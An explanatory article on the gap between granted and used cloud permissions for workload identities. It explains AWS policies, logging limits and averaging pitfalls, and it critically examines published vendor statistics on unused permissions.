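# The gap between granted and used cloud permissions in workload identities

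## How cloud permissions are granted and how their use is recorded

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage and databases over the internet. Customers control what they rent by sending requests, such as to start a machine or read a stored file. The provider carries out a request only if the identity that sent it holds the matching permission, which is the right to perform one named action. Many of these identities belong to software rather than people.

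Reports based on cloud logs and configuration data find that software identities use a few percent of the permissions they hold. The permissions gap is the difference between the permissions an identity holds and those it has used. Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for narrowing this gap, so their methods deserve a close look. Calculating the gap requires counting the permissions granted and the permissions used, and both are harder to count than they sound.

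### Workload identities

The identity of a piece of software is usually called a *workload identity*. Microsoft defines it as an identity that a customer assigns to an application, service, script or container so that the software can authenticate to other systems and use them. A pipeline on GitHub that deploys a website to Azure needs one, and so does a virtual machine on AWS that reads files from storage. Laptops, phones and sensors have device identities, which Microsoft treats separately.

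An employee typically has one identity for a broad range of work, while a program may need several credentials for different systems. Microsoft acknowledges that it is hard to track when a workload identity was created or should be revoked. Personnel departments list employees who resign, but there is no such list of scripts that are no longer needed.

Cloud providers use different terms for workload identities. In Azure, these identities are part of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and come as applications, service principals and managed identities. An application is a template, and a service principal is its local copy, which holds access in one organisation's directory. A managed identity is a service principal whose credentials Azure manages for developers. On Google Cloud, a customer can grant access to a service account, which a program then uses as its identity. Google Cloud also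 provides a separate type of identity for generative AI agents, which lasts as long as the agent does.

On AWS, software usually acts through a *role*, a set of permissions that others can assume for a limited time. But people can assume roles too, and some programs instead sign their requests with the access key of an "IAM user", a type of identity in AWS's identity and access management (IAM) service that both people and programs use. The number of roles is therefore only a rough estimate of the number of workload identities.

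### Inside a policy

An identity gets its permissions from a *policy*, a document that lists the actions the identity may perform and the resources it may perform them on. Most AWS policies are written in JSON, a structured text format, and divided into statements. The policy below suits a thumbnail program that reads pictures from one bucket (a container for files in S3, AWS's storage service) and writes smaller copies to another.

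```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::photos/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::photos-resized/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The effect of a statement is either Allow or Deny. The action names a service and an operation. For example, `s3:GetObject` reads a stored file and `s3:PutObject` writes one. The resource field limits the action to particular resources, here every object in the bucket `photos` for reading and every object in `photos-resized` for writing. An optional condition can narrow a statement further, for example to users who have logged in with a second factor.

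When an administrator attaches a policy to a role, the role is the implied *principal*, the identity that makes the request. AWS does not allow a principal field in such a policy. A separate document, the role's trust policy, specifies who can assume the role. If the thumbnail program runs on Lambda, AWS's service for running single functions on demand, the trust policy lists Lambda as its principal. A person could not assume the role unless someone changed the trust policy.

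Yi explains in *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2024) that AWS denies access by default, so an identity with no policy can do nothing. One matching Allow in any of its policies is enough to grant a right, but an explicit Deny overrides any number of Allows. A permissions boundary, or a "service control policy" that covers a whole organisation, sets a ceiling but grants nothing, so the identity keeps only the rights that both the ceiling and its own policies allow. A policy on a resource such as a bucket can grant rights that are absent from the identity's own policies. A count based only on a role's own policies may therefore include permissions that a ceiling cancels and miss some that a bucket policy grants.

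A policy doesn't have to list actions one by one, because it can use an asterisk as a *wildcard*, which matches anything. `dynamodb:Get*` covers every action of the database service DynamoDB whose name begins with Get. `s3:*` covers every S3 action. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of AWS functions with public source code, counts 106 of these. A bare `*` covers every action of every service. Asterisks also work in the resource field, where one can cover every resource of a given kind in the account.

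The number of permissions granted can rise without any decision by the customer. A wildcard covers every action that matches its pattern, including actions that AWS introduces after the policy is written. Managed policies, which AWS writes and maintains for common uses, can also widen unnoticed. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 AWS inadvertently added `s3:GetObject` to its support service's managed policy, which was meant to give access only to metadata.

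### A function that resizes images

AWS's *Tutorial* on thumbnails, in the Lambda documentation, contains a working version of the program. When someone uploads a picture to the first bucket, S3 triggers the function, which shrinks the picture and saves the result in a second bucket whose name ends in `-resized`. The function needs exactly two S3 permissions, `s3:GetObject` to fetch the picture and `s3:PutObject` to save the result.

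Suppose now that a developer in a hurry gives the function's role `s3:*` on all resources. By the 2026 count the role holds 106 S3 permissions. It uses 2, and 104 are left over, among them the rights to delete stored files, to list every bucket in the account, to delete buckets and to rewrite the rules on who may open them. The usage ratio, permissions used in a period divided by permissions granted, is 2/106, or 1.9%. (This leaves out three permissions with which the function writes its own log messages.)

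AWS's sample policy is much narrower than that. It allows only the two actions the function needs, but it still allows them on every object in every bucket.

| Policy on the role | S3 permissions granted | Used | Left over | Usage ratio | What the role can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:*` on all resources | 106 | 2 | 104 | 1.9% | Any S3 action on any bucket in the account |
| AWS's sample policy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | Reading and writing files in any bucket in the account |
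| The policy printed above | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | Reading files in one bucket, writing files in another |

The sample policy and the narrow one both get a perfect score, even though the sample policy lets the function read every file the account stores. This is because the ratio counts actions, not how many resources each action covers. It also weights every action equally, so permission to read a bucket's labels counts as much as permission to delete the bucket. A policy can therefore have a high ratio and still grant very broad access, although a low ratio does show that many granted actions went unused.

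The role with `s3:*` violates the *principle of least privilege*. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated this principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They saw its main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error.

AWS likewise advises customers to start with minimum permissions and add more as needed, which it considers safer than starting with lenient permissions and trying to tighten them later. But the same guidance offers customers an alternative, which is to start with a managed policy or a wildcard, monitor which permissions the identity uses, and then write a narrow policy. Nothing forces them to write the narrow policy. If they don't, the function works just as well and the role keeps its original permissions.

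### Credentials

A program must authenticate to use its permissions, with credentials that may or may not expire. A program that assumes an AWS role receives a temporary token and requests a new one when it expires. The customer can set the token to last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A *long-lived key*, such as an AWS user's access key or a Google Cloud service account key, stays valid until someone revokes it. Google Cloud describes service account keys as powerful credentials and offers federation as an alternative, in which a program running elsewhere exchanges proof from its own identity provider for short-lived Google credentials.

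Old keys carry risks of their own, but replacing them with temporary tokens does not reduce an identity's permissions. The thumbnail function would still have the same 104 spare permissions. A token that expires in an hour normally carries all of the role's permissions, unless the program asks for a narrower session, and the program can fetch another token at any time. The identity therefore has *standing access*, which means it has access all the time, whether or not a task is under way.

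### How use becomes visible

Evidence of use comes mainly from *audit logs*, in which the provider records who did what in the cloud and when. Management events are actions on the resources themselves, such as creating a virtual machine, deleting a bucket or changing a policy. Data events are actions on what the resources contain, such as reading a file or querying a database. Programs produce many data events, and providers usually do not log them unless the customer asks.

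CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, does not record data events by default, and AWS charges extra to record them. AWS's *Logging data events* lists reading, writing and deleting S3 files among these events. AWS's logging guideline *WKLD.07* recommends recording them for buckets that hold sensitive or business-critical data.

In S3, the thumbnail function only reads and writes files, so under the default settings the log records none of its S3 activity. An analyst who divided the S3 actions in that log by the S3 permissions granted would get 0 out of 106, even if the function resized thousands of pictures a day. Missing data events therefore lower the usage ratio and make the permissions gap look wider than it is. An analysis can avoid this error by using only accounts that log data events or by removing the unlogged actions from both counts, but readers can judge the result only if the analysis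 states which method it used.

By default, Google Cloud and Azure both record changes to resources but few reads, so read permissions are the most likely to look unused. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot turn off Admin Activity logs, which record changes to resources, but Data Access logs are off by default for every service except the BigQuery data warehouse. Data Access logs cover reads of a resource's configuration as well as access to stored files. Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* describes a log that records management operations by default but rarely captures reads. Azure records operations such as fetching a secret from a vault in separate resource logs, which it does not collect until the customer sets them up.

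Azure also deletes activity log entries after 90 days unless the customer exports them. This limits the *observation window*, the period of logs an analyst searches for signs of use. An analyst who has only the default log can't distinguish a permission that an identity last used four months ago from one it never used.

AWS also keeps a more compact record than its logs, called "last accessed" information. It shows when each role last tried to use a service and, for some actions, when the role last tried that action. The service dates go back at least 400 days, much further than Azure's default log. According to AWS, they include attempts that it refused, so a service can appear as used even if the role never gained access. For individual actions, the record covers management actions but not data events. AWS began tracking actions in April 2020 for S3, in April 2021 for virtual machines,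 IAM and Lambda, and in May 2023 for everything else.

For the thumbnail role, this record would show recent use of S3 but no date for either `s3:GetObject` or `s3:PutObject`. This is more useful than the default log because the role does not look idle, but an administrator still could not tell from it which of the 106 permissions to keep.

The record also omits `iam:PassRole`, the right to hand a role to another service, which an identity can sometimes use to gain powers well beyond its own. It leaves out access granted by policies on resources too. According to AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM*, a tracked service or action with no recorded use is labeled "Not accessed in the tracking period". An action that AWS does not track can be missing from the list, so its absence is not evidence that the role never used it.

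Even a complete log cannot be compared directly with a policy, because logs record operations while policies grant actions, and the two do not match one to one. AWS notes that some operations have no action of the same name, and that some services have "permission only" actions with no directly corresponding operation. An analyst who searches the log for the name of each granted action can therefore mark a permission as unused when the program relied on it. The same difficulties affect the tools that turn logs into smaller policies, including AWS's own, which drafts a policy from a role's CloudTrail history over a chosen period.

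## The share of granted permissions that is used

The thumbnail role's usage ratio of 2/106 describes a single identity. Published reports give one ratio for thousands or even millions of identities, and the method analysts choose for combining the individual results can change that ratio tenfold.

### Averaging over many identities

Suppose an organisation has three workload identities. Identity A holds 10,000 permissions and uses 50, B holds 100 and uses 20, and C holds 500 and uses none.

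| Identity | Permissions granted | Permissions used | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| C | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| All three, pooled | 10,600 | 70 | 0.7% |
| Mean of the three ratios | | | 6.8% |

The pooled ratio is the total number of permissions used divided by the total number granted, which is the chance that a permission picked at random from the organisation's grants was used. The mean of the ratios is the share of its permissions that an identity picked at random is expected to use. Both are correct, but someone who reads "identities use 0.7% of their permissions" will probably imagine that each of the three identities uses about 0.7%, when only A does.

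The pooled ratio is also a kind of mean, one that weights each identity by the number of permissions it holds. A holds 94% of the permissions in the example, so its ratio almost settles the result:

0.9434 × 0.5% + 0.0094 × 20% + 0.0472 × 0% = 0.66%

The two figures therefore respond differently when an administrator removes unused permissions. Cutting B down to the 20 permissions it uses raises the mean from 6.8% to 33.5%, while the pooled ratio stays at 0.7%. Cutting A from 10,000 permissions to 1,000 instead raises the pooled ratio to 4.4% and the mean only to 8.3%. The cut to A removes 9,000 unused permissions and the cut to B removes 80, so the pooled ratio is the better guide to how much unused access exists, while the mean better reflects how well a typical identity's policy fits its work.

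Idle identities also lower the mean. Leaving out C, which used none of its permissions, raises it to just over 10% but barely changes the pooled ratio. An analyst should therefore state whether idle identities are counted.

Some reports give the share of identities below a usage threshold instead of an average. In the example, two of the three identities use less than 5% of their permissions. This figure can't be converted into either average because it doesn't show how many permissions each identity holds.

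### The CloudKnox and Microsoft reports

The longest series of usage ratios began with CloudKnox Security, a Californian company that sold software for managing cloud permissions. In April 2021 it published results from more than 150 organisations. On AWS, more than 95% of identities used less than 2% of the permissions granted to them. On Azure, more than 90% used less than 2%, and on Google Cloud, more than 90% used less than 5%. More than 95% also used less than 5% on vSphere, VMware's software for running virtual machines in a company's own data centre.

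Microsoft bought CloudKnox later that year. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organisations and found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. This is the strongest single claim that CloudKnox's results support across the three big clouds. Other findings match to the percentage point, such as the 65% of enterprises that let anonymous visitors read Azure storage containers. The two publications almost certainly describe the same data, so they amount to one measurement.

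A graphic in the 2021 report restates this result as "95% of permissions are unused", which does not follow. If nine identities each hold 100 permissions and use 4, and a tenth holds 10,000 and uses 5,000, then nine in ten identities use less than 5% of their permissions, but 46% of all granted permissions are used. Real clouds are unlikely to look like this, since identities with the broadest grants tend to use the smallest share of them, but the share of identities below 5% does not rule it out on its own.

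Two years later, Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* gave an average for the first time. Over 500 risk assessments, identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them. Workload identities used less than 5%, and "super admins", identities with access to everything, used less than 2% on average. Microsoft concluded that the permissions gap had increased since 2021, but its figures don't show this because the 2021 result was a threshold and the 2023 result an average. An average of 1% would also have fitted the 2021 data, in which nearly all identities on AWS and Azure used less than 2% of their permissions.

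Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* gives figures for 2023. Microsoft's permission-management product, by then called Entra Permissions Management, found 209 million identities in its customers' clouds, of which 174.3 million were workload identities and 34.5 million were human. Workload identities used 3% of the permissions granted to them, compared with 2% for all identities.

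Microsoft does not state in any of these reports how it averaged. A pooled ratio is more likely than a plain mean, based on thin evidence from the 2024 figures. Workload identities made up 83% of the total, so if every identity counted equally, they alone would contribute 0.83 × 3%, or 2.5%, to an overall figure that Microsoft put at 2%. A plain mean fits only if rounding explains the difference, for example if the true figures were 2.6% for workloads and 2.4% overall. A pooled ratio fits more easily, for example if human identities held half of all permissions and used 1% of them.

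Another pair of numbers in the 2024 report shows the same problem with averages. Microsoft writes that there are ten workload identities for every human one, but its totals of 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human ones give a ratio of about five. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but it may have calculated a ratio for each organisation and averaged those, which would give small companies, with their 50 workload identities per person, as much weight as large ones.

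The step from 1% to 2% also doesn't show that the gap narrowed. Rounding could account for much of it, since 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%. Microsoft also reported that the share of workload identities that were inactive fell from 80% to 40% between 2022 and 2023. In a mean that includes inactive identities, this change alone would triple the workload ratio, because three times as many identities would have a ratio above zero. The reports don't show whether the ratio for workload identities rose or fell, because "less than 5%" could have been more or less than 3%.

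### Permissions that exist and permissions that an identity holds

A ratio also depends on what its author counts as a granted permission. In its 2021 and 2023 reports, Microsoft wrote that more than 40,000 permissions "can be granted" across the main cloud platforms. This is the number of different permissions that the providers offer. In its 2024 report, Microsoft gave a comparable number, 51,000, but described these as permissions "granted" to the 209 million identities.

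The 51,000 permissions that Microsoft counts across 209 million identities must be different permissions, each of which many identities may hold. Otherwise there would be only one permission for every 4,100 identities. Microsoft then writes that only 2% "of the 51,000" were used. The more natural reading, which the rest of the report supports, is that identities used on average 2% of the permissions each held. Read strictly, the sentence would mean that all the identities together used only about 1,000 different permissions, so it is easy to misread when quoted on its own.

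Microsoft reports a 22% increase from 2022, but growth from 40,000 to 51,000 would be 27.5%. The two figures agree if the earlier count, given only as "over 40,000", was about 41,800.

When providers add permissions to the catalogue, the ratio falls for any identity whose policy contains a broad wildcard. Suppose an identity holds all 40,000 permissions in a catalogue and uses 400 of them, a ratio of 1%. If the catalogue grows to 51,000, the identity holds all 51,000 but still uses 400, so its ratio falls to 0.8%, although no administrator granted anything. An identity whose policy names 100 permissions individually would keep its ratio.

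AWS's catalogue of actions appears to have more than doubled since 2020. Security Boulevard's *Amazon Web Services Identity and Access Management by the Numbers* (2020) counted almost 8,000 actions across 248 services, while the *AWS IAM Data Dashboard*, an undated community count, lists about 18,300 across 437. Write actions, which change something, rose from 3,952 to 10,117 and make up more than half of the increase, though the two sources may sort actions differently, since only the older one has a separate category for tagging. A role with full access to AWS that uses 80 different actions uses 1.0% of its permissions by the older count and 0.4% by the newer one.

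AWS steadily adds new permissions. Sonrai Security, which sells cloud access controls, publishes a monthly series on new AWS permissions it considers privileged. The series' *Jan Recap* (2026) lists some that can be used to reroute network traffic and weaken filtering. AWS also revises its managed policies often. ReadOnlyAccess, created in February 2015, had reached version 185 by May 2026, or about one revision every three weeks.

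Very broad grants also keep the ratio low. An identity that holds 40,000 permissions would have to use 2,000 different ones to reach 5%, and few programs need that many. By Microsoft's count, more than half of all identities have access to everything. If that is right, a pooled ratio of 1% or 2% mostly reflects how broad those grants are, and would stay low even if the identities were very active.

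The word "permission" has more than one meaning in these reports. Microsoft defines it as the ability to perform an action on a resource, so the right to read files in two buckets would be two permissions. But the catalogue of 40,000 can only be a count of actions. Counting pairs of actions and resources would give far larger numbers and usually a lower share used, because a program that is allowed to read every bucket typically reads only a few.

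### Sysdig's 90% and 98%

Sysdig, which sells cloud and container security software, publishes an annual report on its customers' systems. The summary of its *2023 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* puts the share of granted permissions that go unused at 90%. Its *2024 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* puts it at 98%. Sysdig wrote in 2024 that the struggle to assign suitable permissions was "only getting worse". Digitalisation World's *Companies prioritise convenience and speed over security* presented the two figures as a worsening trend.

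The two editions counted different populations. The 2023 figure of 90% covered only non-administrator users, over a 90-day window. The 2024 figure of 98% covered human and machine identities together, and Sysdig gave no window. Adding machine identities was bound to raise the figure, because Sysdig had separately found in the 2023 edition that more than 98% of the permissions granted to them had gone unused for at least 90 days.

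By a rough calculation, the change in which identities were counted could explain part or all of the rise. In the 2023 edition, 58% of identities were non-human. If they left 98% of their permissions unused and all the others left 90%, the mean over everyone would have been about 95%. The result would be closer to 98% if it were calculated over all permissions pooled together and machines held most of them. Including administrators would also raise it because, according to Sysdig, they too used only a small fraction of their permissions. The 2023 figure on the 2024 basis was therefore probably between 95% and 98%, and the real change may have been anywhere from zero to about three percentage points. For machine identities, which matter most here, Sysdig's two editions show no sign of a change.

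Sysdig also mentions machine identities with "hundreds of thousands" of unnecessary permissions that had gone unused for more than a year. If this number applies to a single identity, it is several times larger than Microsoft's catalogue for all the big clouds combined, so Sysdig would be counting something other than distinct actions, perhaps pairs of actions and resources. It may also have added up several identities. The report has no definition that settles this, so Sysdig's 2% and Microsoft's 2% may not measure the same thing.

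### Whose clouds the reports cover

The table gives the basis of each ratio. "Not stated" in the fourth column refers only to the window for the usage ratio. Microsoft does state a window for inactive identities, which it defines as those unused for 90 days.

| Report | Sample | Share of permissions used | Observation window | Averaging method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Risk assessments at over 150 organisations | Less than 5% by over 90% of identities | Not stated | None; share below a threshold |
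| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 1% overall, less than 5% by workload identities | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds | 2% overall, 3% by workload identities | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sysdig, 2023 | Customers' cloud accounts | 10% by users without administrator rights, less than 2% by non-human identities | 90 days | Not stated |
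| Sysdig, 2024 | Customers' cloud accounts | 2% by human and machine identities | Not stated | Not stated |

All of these organisations were customers or potential customers of the company that published the result. CloudKnox offered enterprises a free risk assessment, a common way to find buyers, and the 2021 and 2023 reports are based on risk assessments. An organisation that agrees to one may already suspect that its permissions are excessive, and it has usually not yet used the product to fix them. Both factors would make the gap look wider than it is elsewhere. But companies looking for specialised security tools may also be more careful than most, which would make the gap look narrower. No report compares its sample with organisations outside it, so the net effect is unknown.

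Microsoft's sample also changed between editions. The 2024 figures come from the clouds of customers who had the product running, some of whom had used it to remove permissions. Customers who had used it since 2022 improved by 21 points on Microsoft's "permission creep index", a score based on the gap between granted and used permissions and on access to high-risk resources. Customers who remove unused permissions should have a higher usage ratio than organisations getting their first assessment. This is another reason the ratio could have risen from 1% to 2% without any improvement among cloud users in general.

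A few very large organisations can dominate such a sample. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found an average of 41,605 service accounts per organisation, but 5,330 after excluding the 11% of organisations with the most extreme numbers of users or service accounts. One organisation had more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. If Microsoft's 209 million identities are spread as unevenly, a few customers could largely determine its ratio. Microsoft doesn't report how many customers there were or how much they varied.

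The same Sysdig report shows why vendors' arithmetic is worth checking. Sysdig (2025) gives averages of 41,605 service accounts and 915 users, a ratio of about 45 to 1, but announced that machine identities outnumber human ones by 40,000 to 1, which is roughly the difference between the two averages. For the filtered data, 5,330 service accounts and 152 users, Sysdig correctly calculated a ratio of 35 to 1.

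Neither Microsoft nor Sysdig states in these reports whether it had data events, which default logs mostly leave out, or how it treated permissions whose use the logs can't show. The error from unlogged use depends on the identity. For one that holds 40,000 permissions and uses 400 according to the logs, adding 20 unlogged actions would raise the ratio only from 1% to 1.05%. For the thumbnail function with its narrow policy, the default log gives a ratio of 0% when the true ratio is 100%. Missing data events can therefore badly distort a mean of ratios while barely changing a pooled ratio.

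Sampling, averaging and logging could plausibly turn a true 6% into a reported 2%. It is much less plausible that they could turn 50% into 2%, at least for a pooled ratio, and both vendors found low single-digit percentages for workload or machine identities. The claim that these identities leave most of their permissions unused is therefore well supported for the vendors' customers, but the exact percentage and its change from year to year are not. In an academic alternative, Yeboah-Duako and Datta compare policies with the permissions that a program's source code needs, but they use no activity logs and so produce no usage ratio.

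### Ratios published since 2024

Microsoft has retired Entra Permissions Management, the product that supplied the data for its series. In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025) told customers that Microsoft would stop selling the product to new customers that spring and withdraw it later. The retirement took effect on 1 November 2025, after a one-month extension. Microsoft said it was focusing its product range, and referred customers to the security company Delinea for a replacement. Microsoft Defender for Cloud kept two of the product's functions: finding highly privileged identities and calculating the permission creep index.

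Sysdig's 2025 report also repeats the 98% from the year before and offers no new measurement. Sysdig instead assessed identity "from a different perspective", mainly by counting accounts and risky settings. For the 2026 edition, Sysdig (2026) analysed software across hundreds of thousands of cloud identities, but Morin's (2026) account of the main findings, in *Cloud security has hit its human limits*, contains no usage ratio. The most recent ratio specific to workload identities in these publications is therefore still Microsoft's 3%, which describes 2023 and can't reflect any effect of the AI agents that organisations have since begun to deploy in their clouds.

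Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* reports a share of identities, although its title describes a share of permissions. Among identities with access to sensitive permissions, such as those that can destroy data or change other identities' rights, 92% did not use those permissions over 90 days. These identities might still use most of their other permissions every day. The result is informative about workloads because 87% of the identities that did not use their sensitive permissions were machines.

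Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives a true ratio of used to granted permissions, but for people rather than workloads. Oso, which sells access-control software, and the data security company Cyera studied 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions in business applications, an average of 1,500 each. The workers used 4% of these permissions over 90 days. Oso defines its measure more clearly than the cloud reports do, counting a permission to read documents as fully used once someone reads one. Oso reports separately that people opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

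Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) shows that much of this result comes from people who never open an application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. These two figures don't simply combine to give the headline figure of 96% unused. If 4% of workers use 17% of their permissions and the rest use none, the mean share used across all workers is 0.7%. A pooled ratio of 4% would require the active workers to hold nearly a quarter of all permissions, or much higher activity in a few large applications. Neither company explains the calculation.

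Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that "already take security seriously" and calls on large infrastructure providers to do similar analyses. The study can't replace a measurement of workload identities, because an accountant who ignores a sales application has little in common with a program that runs the same task every night. But it does show that a gap of this size also exists outside cloud infrastructure, in a different population and a different kind of software.

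## The share of identities with at least one excess permission

Some of the most quoted figures about cloud permissions count identities or organisations instead of permissions. Unit 42, for example, reports that 99% of cloud identities have excessive permissions. An identity counts towards that 99% if even one of its permissions goes unused, so the figure measures something different from Sysdig's similar-looking finding that 98% of permissions go unused.

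### Three different counts

Suppose ten organisations have 100 identities each, and every identity holds 100 permissions. If 1,000 of these 100,000 permissions go unused, the share of permissions unused is 1%, but the shares of identities and organisations with at least one unused permission depend on where the unused permissions are.

| Where the 1,000 unused permissions are | Permissions unused | Identities with an unused permission | Organisations with such an identity |
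|---|---|---|---|
| One on every identity | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 permissions of one identity in each organisation | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Ten on every identity in one organisation | 1% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, every identity uses 99 of its 100 permissions. Few real clouds have a gap this small, yet 100% of the identities have at least one excess permission.

The more permissions an identity holds, the harder it is to stay out of the count. If an identity holds *n* permissions, and each has a probability *u* of use during the observation window, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes unused is 1 − *u*ⁿ. Unit 42 found that a policy written and managed by an AWS customer grants 491 permissions on average. With a 99% chance of use for each one, the result is:

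1 − 0.99⁴⁹¹ = 99.3%

An identity counts as over-permissioned unless it uses every permission it holds, so almost every identity would count even in a cloud where 99% of permissions were used. In practice, permissions tend to go unused together, which lowers this share somewhat for a given rate of use. A program that never touches a database, for example, uses none of its database permissions.

The share of organisations with at least one faulty identity rises in the same way with the number of identities each has, so it partly reflects their size. If one identity in 1,000 has a fault, an organisation with 100 identities has about a 10% chance of having at least one faulty identity, while an organisation with 5,000 has a 99.3% chance.

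### Unit 42's 99%

The 99% figure comes from Unit 42's *Identity and Access Management*, a report published in 2022. Between January and March of that year, Unit 42 studied more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at over 200 organisations. All the organisations were customers of Prisma Cloud, a security product of Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 called an identity overly permissive if it held permissions it had not used in the past 60 days. About 6,800 identities, or 1%, had used all their permissions in that period.

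The sample includes people as well as software, and Unit 42 doesn't report them separately. But the overall failure rate is so close to 100% that there is little room for the software rate to differ. Even if only half of the identities belonged to software, and all 6,800 that passed were among them, 98% of the software identities would still have failed.

Unit 42 calculated each identity's effective permissions, which should account for ceilings and resource policies. It does not explain how it treated data events. If it relied on default logs, even the thumbnail function with its narrow policy would count as having an excess permission. A program that runs once a quarter could also count as having one under a 60-day window.

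The test counts a role with full administrator access the same as a role whose only spare permission is to read a bucket's labels, so the 99% can't show how much excess access exists. Unit 42 published a more useful measure from the same data, the share of granted permissions used within 60 days. Depending on the type of policy, this ranged from 0.68% to 3.8%, which is close to Microsoft's 1% to 3%. Even at 3.8%, an identity with 491 permissions would use only about 19. These rates suggest that most of the identities that failed Unit 42's test probably had many excess permissions.

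Unit 42 described its 99% figure inconsistently. The foreword applies it to "IAM policies" instead of identities, and a later passage applies it to roles, groups and accounts with privileges "that exceed their intended purpose", although the study measured whether privileges were used, not what they were intended for.

The figure appears again in Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, which credits it to an undated Unit 42 analysis of more than 680,000 identities. That analysis is almost certainly the 2022 study. The 2026 report draws on Unit 42's threat research and more than 750 security incidents it handled between October 2024 and September 2025, and describes no new sample of identities. A new sample would be unlikely to match the old one in size, result and 60-day limit all at once.

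In 2026, Palo Alto Networks still gives the 99% figure but changes the wording, describing excessive permissions, "some unused for 60 days or more". In 2022, a permission counted as excessive if it had gone unused for 60 days. The new wording suggests that Unit 42 had another way of identifying excess, and readers could easily take it as evidence that nothing had changed by 2025, but the data can't support either conclusion.

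Other publications have repeated the number with even less context. Capraro, writing for the security company ReliaQuest about the third quarter of 2025, lists it as a key point and, in the text, credits it only to "researchers". Cybersecurity Dive then reported it as a statistic ReliaQuest had presented and mentioned no other source. The number likely came from Unit 42, so these apparently separate findings probably come from one measurement made in early 2022.

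Entro Security, which sells protection for the credentials that software uses, has published similar figures. Its *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that 90% of tokens have excessive permissions. Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities* cites the same report for a figure of 97% among non-human identities. Entro does not define "excessive", and it combines customers' data with surveys and other companies' reports, so its figures can't confirm Unit 42's.

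### Sonrai's 92%

Sonrai Security reports that an average of 92% of identities with sensitive permissions did not use them over 90 days. The sample was 25 large enterprises with more than 10,000 cloud accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024). The enterprises had an average of 11,290 identities each, 81% of which were machines.

Sonrai appears to count an identity only if it used none of its sensitive permissions, while Unit 42 counts any identity with at least one unused permission of any kind. Sonrai's much stricter criterion does not by itself push the share close to 100%, so its 92% is more informative than Unit 42's 99%, even though it is lower.

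At least about 91% of machine identities with sensitive permissions did not use them. Of every 100 identities with sensitive permissions, 92 did not use them, and 87% of those 92, or about 80, were machines. The minimum assumes that the 8 identities that did use them were all machines too, which gives 80 out of 88.

Some of these identities did nothing during the period. Sonrai found that 61% of all identities were unused. If the same share applies to identities with sensitive access, then of every 100, 61 were idle, 31 were active but did not use their sensitive permissions, and 8 used them. Among the active ones, 79% would have left their sensitive permissions unused, and this figure is a better guide to how well policies fit the software that is running.

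The 92% has changed meaning as Sonrai and others have repeated it. In a heading of its own report, Sonrai presents it as a share of the "permissions attack surface", which the report does not define. Security Boulevard writes that the identities themselves were not used for more than 90 days, which would make them all dormant. The title of Sonrai's later post applies the figure to cloud permissions, but the data cannot support this, because an identity that used none of its sensitive permissions may hold any number of them.

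The post also applies the 92% to a hypothetical enterprise with 11,000 identities, which gives 10,120 with privileges they don't use. But Sonrai measured the 92% only among identities with sensitive access. If 3,000 of the 11,000 had such access, the correct number would be 2,760. By Unit 42's looser test, 10,120 might even be too low, but Sonrai didn't use that test.

### Tenable's 52%

The *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, which the security company Tenable (2026) published in February, uses data that Tenable's cloud security product collected from public cloud and enterprise environments between April and October 2025. Some of the findings on AI extend to December. Tenable's web page and blog post about the report don't give the number of organisations or identities in the sample. The report concentrates on excess permissions of critical severity, which appear to be administrator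 rights or the ability to obtain them.

Tenable reports figures of 52% for non-human identities and 37% for human ones, but its statements differ on what these are percentages of. Tenable's blog post *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) states that 52% of non-human identities have critical excess permissions. Brinton Taylor, a product marketing manager at Tenable, told Information Security Buzz that 52% of organisations have such identities. The company's press release states only that non-human identities "represent higher risk (52%) than human users (37%)", without specifying a denominator. Salivio (2026), in *AI, cloud adoption driving new surge in cyber exposure*, interpreted this as 52% of organisations.

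These readings imply very different numbers of identities with critical excess permissions. Suppose every organisation has 1,000 non-human identities, each with the same independent chance of holding such permissions. If about 1 identity in 1,400 held them, 52% of organisations would have at least one such identity. If 52% of identities held them, practically every organisation would have hundreds.

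The full report supports reading the 52% figure as a share of organisations. One of its key findings is that a share "of organizations possess non-human identities with critical" excess permissions, and 52% is the number that fits. The 18% next to it belongs to a separate finding about roles that AWS's AI services can assume. The chart description in Tenable's blog post also refers to "orgs", which contradicts the caption.

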